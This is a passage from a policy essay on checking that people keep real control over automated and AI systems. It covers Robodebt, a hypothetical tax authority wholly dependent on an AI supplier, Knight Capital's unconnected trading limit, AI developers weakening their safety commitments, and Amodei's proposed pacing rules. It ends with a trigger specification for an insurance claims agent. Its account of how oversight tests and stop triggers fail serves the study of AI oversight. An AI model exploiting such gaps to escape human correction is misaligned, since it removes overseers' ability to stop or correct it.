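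A fall from 70 to 30 percent over a decade would be a serious warning, although Norway shows that it wouldn't prove democracy was failing. A stable figure would be only partly reassuring, because in a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise early in automation, then collapse before it is complete.

The share of appeals that succeed is hard to interpret because it depends on who appeals. Suppose software makes 100,000 decisions and a blind audit finds that 4 percent are wrong. If 500 people appeal and 350 win, 70 percent of appeals succeed, but only about 9 percent of the 4,000 wrong decisions are corrected. British tribunals publish success rates for benefit appeals by type of benefit, but not by whether software made the decision. Without an audit, these rates also can't show how many wrong decisions went unchallenged.

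Winning an appeal may not change the system either. Australia's Robodebt scheme automatically averaged people's annual income and used the result to claim that they owed welfare money. In 2017 a tribunal member ruled that a debt calculated this way had no legal basis. The government didn't appeal, so the ruling helped only the person who brought the case, and the scheme continued for more than two years. So an auditor should also count how often a successful appeal leads the agency to correct similar cases.

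A drill can directly measure how well a service runs without AI. Real outages also provide some evidence. In May 2021 a ransomware attack forced Ireland's health service to shut down its computers. Staff went back to pen and paper, hospitals cancelled many appointments, and full recovery took about four months. Financial firms in the EU now have to test every year whether they could keep operating if their computer systems failed, but a firm might pass by switching to a second system. A second system is good protection against a power cut, but switching to it wouldn't show whether staff could do the work if both systems had the same fault.

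### A tax authority with a reviewer for every file

Suppose a tax authority handles 10 million returns a year. Its officers used to spend an hour on each, so it needed 6,250 officers working 1,600 hours a year each. Now an AI system assesses every return, and an officer spends three minutes checking the result. The authority needs 320 officers, few of whom have ever assessed a return from scratch.

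| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Returns that a person reviews | 100% |
| Planted errors that reviewers catch | 92% |
| Single assessments that an officer can reverse within a day | 100% |
| Returns that staff could assess in a year without the AI | 5% |

The last row shows that the officers could do little if they rejected the system altogether. The 320 officers have 512,000 working hours a year between them, so they would need almost 20 years to assess one year's returns by hand. An inspector who looked only at the first three rows would miss this and conclude that people were firmly in control.

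The weakness might first show up in a lawsuit or a price increase. If a court ruled that the system had misread a rule in 400,000 cases, redoing them by hand would take more than three quarters of the officers' time for a year, and new returns would pile up. The authority would probably use the same system to correct the mistakes. If the supplier doubled its price, the finance minister would have to pay it.

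*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how an institution gets into this position. Managers come to see human judgment as an expensive bottleneck, so they delegate more. The staff lose the ability to do the work, and then nobody can contest the results. The paper calls the outcome irreversible, which is too strong for this example, because the authority could train new officers in a few years if it had the money and somebody still knew how to teach them.

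A defender of the system could reasonably object that no modern tax authority can work without computers, and nobody considers this a loss of democratic control. The AI might even make the authority more responsive, since it could apply a new deduction the morning after parliament voted for it, which 6,250 officers never could. But with ordinary tax software, people write the rules and can read them, and officers still decide the difficult cases, which this authority has handed to the AI as well.

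The authority could have officers assess a random 1 percent of returns without seeing the AI's answers. This would take 100,000 hours of work, or 63 extra officers, so the authority wouldn't need to rehire everyone. These officers would keep up their skills, train others and give the authority an independent estimate of how often the AI is wrong. The authority could also prepare an emergency procedure, such as charging everyone the same tax as last year and correcting the bills later, and test it in one district.

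It should also find out what would happen if parliament passed a law that the supplier disliked, such as a higher tax on the profits of AI companies. The authority would then need the supplier's system to work out the supplier's own tax bill. Officers could assess that one return by hand, but the supplier could threaten to withdraw its system, and they couldn't assess the other 10 million returns without it.

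## Who checks, and what follows when a condition fails

Tests of human control protect people only if someone independent carries them out and a bad result forces someone to act. Without that requirement to act, a tax authority could learn that it depends completely on its AI supplier and still do nothing. A trigger is a measured value, fixed in advance, at which a stated action must follow. Stockbrokers have had to put triggers on their automated trading for years, and one of the worst failures happened at a firm that had set a limit but hadn't connected it to anything.

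### Knight Capital's $2 million limit

In late July 2012 Knight Capital, which handled about 10 percent of trading in listed US shares, installed new software on the servers that sent its orders to the exchanges. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked. That server still contained code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the setting that switched the old code on. On the morning of 1 August the server began sending orders without counting how many had already gone through. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Knight lost over $460 million, which nearly bankrupted it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

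*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a US Securities and Exchange Commission order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings, describes the missed warnings. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. The unwanted trades then accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit. Knight hadn't linked this limit to an automatic stop, and its monitoring screen didn't display limits, so staff had to remember them. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of $3.5 billion in shares bought and $3.15 billion in shares sold, together about 3,300 times the limit. At that morning's average pace, the trades would have passed $2 million in less than a second.

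Staff also had no instructions about when to disconnect a faulty system. They tried to repair it while it was still trading. At one point they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which made those servers fail the same way as the eighth.

The relevant rule predated this disaster. The SEC adopted its Market Access Rule on 3 November 2010, and brokers had to comply with most of it from July 2011. *Rule 15c3-5* requires controls designed to block orders above pre-set limits, a review at least once a year, and an annual certificate of compliance from the chief executive. Knight's chief executive signed one in March 2012, less than five months before the loss, without noticing that it certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied.

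Everyone who signed apparently believed that Knight was complying, but staff had only listed its existing controls and confirmed that these worked as intended. They hadn't considered what would happen if the order system itself malfunctioned. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when leftover test data cost it nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that fault but didn't look for others like it.

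Knight paid $12 million in the first case the SEC brought under the rule, according to an SEC press release (2013). It also had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls and report to the regulator, though this came too late to prevent its loss. The SEC's estimates of what the rule costs about 500 brokers, reported in PolicyRisk's *SEC Keeps Brokers' Risk Paperwork Rolling Indefinitely*, add up to about $46 million a year, a tenth of what Knight lost in 45 minutes.

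One failure doesn't prove the rule is useless, because nobody hears about the bad orders that other brokers' limits block. But a chief executive's signature on the annual certificate gives little assurance unless someone has tried to make the controls fail. *Market Access Rule*, from FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, describes periodic testing of the controls as the basis for the certificate.

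### Promises that companies write for themselves

AI developers have promised to use triggers too. In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to have a stated safeguard in place if a model reaches a stated capability, and to pause if the safeguard isn't ready. For example, if a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, the developer won't release it until filters reliably block such help. Holden Karnofsky, who promoted the idea in 2024, argued that people who disagree about whether a danger is coming can still agree on what to do if it arrives.

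Such a promise is easy for a company to make, but it becomes hard to keep once the model exists, customers are waiting and rivals are close behind. By then the company has a strong reason to rewrite the promise, and usually nobody can stop it.

Anthropic published its first set of these commitments in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they set themselves.

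The commitments have had some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for help with weapons. But eight days before the release, it narrowed the security standard it was about to apply, so that the standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Defending against a determined employee is very hard, so the new standard may have been more realistic. Outsiders still had no good way to tell whether Anthropic had corrected a mistake or weakened a standard it was about to miss.

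OpenAI changed its framework a month earlier, reserving the right to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its central promise to stop training more capable models if it couldn't show that its safeguards were adequate. TIME reported that the company would now delay development only if its leaders thought both that Anthropic was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told the magazine that stopping while competitors raced ahead wouldn't help anyone. Anthropic promised regular risk reports and published safety goals instead.

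Kaplan's reason is serious, since a pause by the most careful company could leave a less careful one in the lead. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too. A company that will pause only if its rivals do should say so from the start, so that nobody relies on a stronger promise than it is willing to keep.

Both companies have since paused some of their work anyway. OpenAI disclosed that it had paused training of its most capable models in September 2026. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic has stopped the general release of new frontier models until its safeguards catch up. Anthropic also postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then. These pauses show that a leading developer can pause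 work for a while. But only Anthropic can say whether it is satisfied, so the January condition has no threshold outsiders could check.

California has made such promises a little harder to abandon. SB 53, a state law signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They can change the framework, but they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which a large developer could easily afford.

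### Amodei's five principles

By June 2026 Anthropic thought that publishing safety practices was no longer enough. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for a more substantial role for government, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted mandatory testing. On 30 November he published a fuller outline for legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risks of building AI depend on people's choices, unlike a dice roll with a fixed probability of disaster, and that the right choices can make the risks "very small".

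His first principle is that companies should assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents. Testing only finished products would miss a model that goes wrong inside the company or that someone steals before its release. The second is mandatory testing by government agencies or organizations they license. The government could block a release, or even an internal training run, through a defined administrative process. The third is a legal requirement for companies to embed the outside evaluators he had called for in September.

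The fourth is a speed limit to prevent what Amodei calls "full" recursive self-improvement, which would happen without human intervention or understanding. The fifth is pacing, in which a qualified agency would block the training or deployment of models that reach set capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security. In September Amodei had also considered limiting the computing power that companies use for capabilities research. He now prefers thresholds because they reward companies for making models safer, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

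The speed limit is the most precise of the five. A company that has trained a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" would have to wait before using it to improve future models. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first, and the agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Meanwhile, the company could keep using its older models for research.

An inspector could check such a wait against the computer logs that record which model did which job. But lawmakers would first have to decide which jobs improve future models, and define "significantly" so that a company couldn't train ten slightly better models in a row and argue that none of them counted. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait itself, and Parekh notes that safety and security staff can use the new model during those 14 days. But a safety experiment on how to train a more honest model might also show how to train a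 more capable one.

A wait also delays progress by less than its own length. If W is the wait and the new model would make research s times as fast, then

delay = W × (1 − 1/s)

Suppose the new model would speed up research by 30 percent. During a 60-day wait, researchers with the old model do work that would have taken about 46 days with the new one, so they lose about 14 days. If the new model would double their speed, they lose 30. The speed limit therefore slows research most when each model is a big improvement on the last, which is also when the limit is most needed.

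### Too weak, too costly or self-serving

Some critics think these measures are much too weak. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a simulation to estimate that a 60-day wait for each new model would postpone superintelligence by about four months in total, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Amodei had hoped in September that pacing might gain "even an extra year or two".

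*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gets broadly similar results. It estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Both analyses use models from the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent models would be. Lifland stresses that the estimates are highly uncertain.

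Lifland also estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", but he is comparing it with the gap between US companies, which is rarely more than a few months. The delay was meant to give staff time for safety work, and the company says it helped them find and fix over 18,000 security issues. How serious those issues were matters more than the number of days.

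People disagree more deeply about whether AI development should continue at all for now. Lifland wants to pause it as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown, because he thinks making superintelligent AI safe will probably take many years, and the United States' lead over China is much shorter than that. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had thought Amodei wanted to slow down to 50, but now thinks 85 is closer.

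Lifland would also rather limit computing power than rely on capability thresholds. An inspector can count chips, but deciding whether a model's safety has kept up with its capabilities takes judgment, and researchers are not yet good at it. A limit on computing power, however, slows careful and careless companies equally. Lawmakers could use both, with the computing limit as a backstop while the tests improve.

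Other critics expect the rules to cost too much or to benefit the company that proposed them. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) points out that Anthropic's 14 days fall well short of the 60 to 90 that its chief executive recommends, and attributes this to pressure to keep up with rivals. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a "chilly reception outside Anthropic", and The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, 'Regulate Me, Please!'* (2026) asks who would benefit most. Expensive rules can protect large companies from smaller competitors, and critics also suspect that Anthropic and OpenAI want protection from lawsuits.

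The details of the proposal answer some of this. The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so a small developer of ordinary software wouldn't have to pay to comply. Amodei also says that complying shouldn't protect a company from liability, and that states should be free to pass stricter laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees on both points, though he considers Anthropic's own safety standard "woefully inadequate". But a new company would face the full cost just as it caught up with the leaders, so the suspicion has some basis, although a rule that helps Anthropic can still be a good one.

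Congress may take up some of these ideas after Democrats gain control of both houses in January 2027. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Donald Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, and that any bill would need his signature or enough votes to override his veto. In an essay published the same day as Amodei's, OpenAI's leaders call for shared limits on AI capability that would rise only as safeguards are shown to work, but Parekh notes that they give government no role and name nobody to enforce the limits.

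### Company, auditor, evaluator or regulator

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks. Julie Andersen Hill, a bank regulation expert and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, thinks this comparison misses the main point. Bank supervisors can order a bank to stop an activity, limit its growth, force out its managers and, in extreme cases, close it, while Amodei's evaluators could only investigate and report. Hill also thinks evaluators whom a company chooses, restricts and can ignore look much like an internal compliance department, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入"银行式监管"，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese account of her interview with CNBC.

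Hill was responding to the September proposal. The November version would also let the government block a model. That would address part of her criticism if a law gave evaluators a way to report their findings to an agency that can act. The Manchester Compact would likewise let independent experts check developers, but none of its four guardrails specifies what happens if a developer fails.

| Checker | Access | Independence | Power to stop deployment |
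|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own staff | Almost everything | Low, because managers set their pay and can dismiss them | Only if executives agree |
| Paid auditor | Whatever the contract allows | Limited if the company chooses and pays the auditor | None, though it can refuse to certify |
| Embedded evaluator | Close to an employee's | Better if it can publish freely and takes no payment | None |
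| Regulator with legal powers | Whatever the law allows, if its staff can understand it | Independent of the company, but open to lobbying and political pressure | Can order a stop, which a court may review |

Companies often know most about their own systems, so it makes sense for them to do most of the testing, but Knight shows why they shouldn't be the only ones. A paid auditor is an improvement only if the pay doesn't depend on the result. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this in Gujarat, India, in an experiment published in 2013. Factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The economists randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid the auditors from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings.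 These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to pass a factory that should have failed, and the factories polluted less.

Embedded evaluators can see much more than an ordinary auditor. Albert Ziegler, whose team at the security company XBOW has tested unreleased models for Anthropic and OpenAI, says that testing a model from outside can show whether it is able to do something dangerous. Evaluators may also need to see the system's permissions, safety controls and logs to judge it as a whole. They have no veto, he says, but can force a company to make an informed decision. That helps when the company's leaders would stop if they knew the facts, but not when they know them and want to go ahead, or when the company can redact the most important evidence, as Anthropic did with METR's report.

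Legal powers don't guarantee action either. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve concluded that its supervisors had seen many of the problems but hadn't acted forcefully enough. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that regulators have since set a higher threshold for criticizing banks at all, and that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat wants them to reverse this.

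A legal trigger that required a company to stop whenever an embedded evaluator reported a specified result could help with that problem. An official would then have to justify letting the company continue, rather than having to justify stopping it, often against the advice of the company's lawyers and before any disaster has occurred.

### A one-page specification for an insurance agent

Suppose an insurer uses an AI agent to handle home insurance claims. The agent pays small claims by itself. It also proposes 2,000 denials a month, and human adjusters review each one before the customer gets a decision. About one proposed denial in 20 is wrong. With invented numbers, the insurer's promise might look like this:

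| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Condition | Adjusters stop at least 90 percent of wrongful denials. An offer of less than 80 percent of what the policy provides counts as a denial. |
| Automatic limit | The agent can pay up to €2,000 per claim and €150,000 per day. The software blocks anything above either limit until a manager approves it. |
| Test | Auditors plant 100 wrongful denials among the month's real ones, based on old claims that a court or ombudsman has settled. |
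| Frequency | Every month, on days that the adjusters don't know in advance |
| Threshold | Adjusters must catch at least 85 of the 100. |
| Checker | An audit firm that the insurance regulator picks at random and pays from a levy on insurers |
| Trigger | Adjusters catch fewer than 85, or the auditor has no result within ten days of the end of the month. |
| Action | Within 24 hours, the agent stops proposing denials. Adjusters decide those claims themselves for a month, and for longer if they haven't passed a new test on practice files. |
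| Changes | The regulator must approve any change 90 days in advance, and no change can take effect during a stop. |

Under a looser definition of a denial, the agent could offer a customer €10 for a burst pipe and call the claim paid. A missing result counts as a failure because an insurer that expects a bad result might delay the audit. The auditor should also plant some sound denials and report how many the adjusters overturn.

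The threshold is lower than the condition's 90 percent to allow for chance. Adjusters who catch 90 percent of errors on average will catch fewer than 90 out of 100 in about five months out of twelve. At a 90 percent threshold, each of those months would bring a false alarm. If deciding a claim from scratch takes an adjuster 40 minutes longer than reviewing a proposed denial, 2,000 claims take 1,333 extra hours, so each stop costs about €60,000 at €45 an hour.

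| Stop if adjusters catch fewer than | Monthly chance of a false alarm | Average monthly cost of false alarms | Monthly chance of noticing a fall to 80 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 42% | €25,000 | 99% |
| 88 | 20% | €11,900 | 97% |
| 85 | 4% | €2,400 | 87% |
| 80 | 0.1% | €50 | 44% |

The second and third columns apply when the adjusters' true catch rate is still 90 percent. If it falls to 80 percent, ten more customers a month wrongly lose their claims. On average, the test would detect this drop after a little over one month with a threshold of 85, and after more than two months with a threshold of 80. The lower threshold would save about €28,000 a year, but about 11 more customers would go without money they were owed each time the adjusters' performance fell this far. Raising the threshold from 85 to 88 would cost an extra €114,000 a year and spare only about one customer each time.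 So 85 seems reasonable for home insurance. For a medical insurer, the higher cost might well be worth paying, because a wrongful denial can delay someone's cancer treatment.

The insurer also needs enough people to carry out the action. The extra 1,333 hours are a month's work for about ten adjusters, who must be able to decide claims without the agent. If the insurer has dismissed them, a stop will leave thousands of customers waiting, and the regulator may feel obliged to let the agent carry on. The insurer should rehearse a stop once a year, as nuclear plants rehearse manual actions. The regulator would choose the week and give no warning. During that week, the auditor would also submit fake claims above the payment limits to check that the software blocks them. If the adjusters can't get through the week's roughly 500 claims, the insurer should hire more adjusters before giving the agent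 more work.
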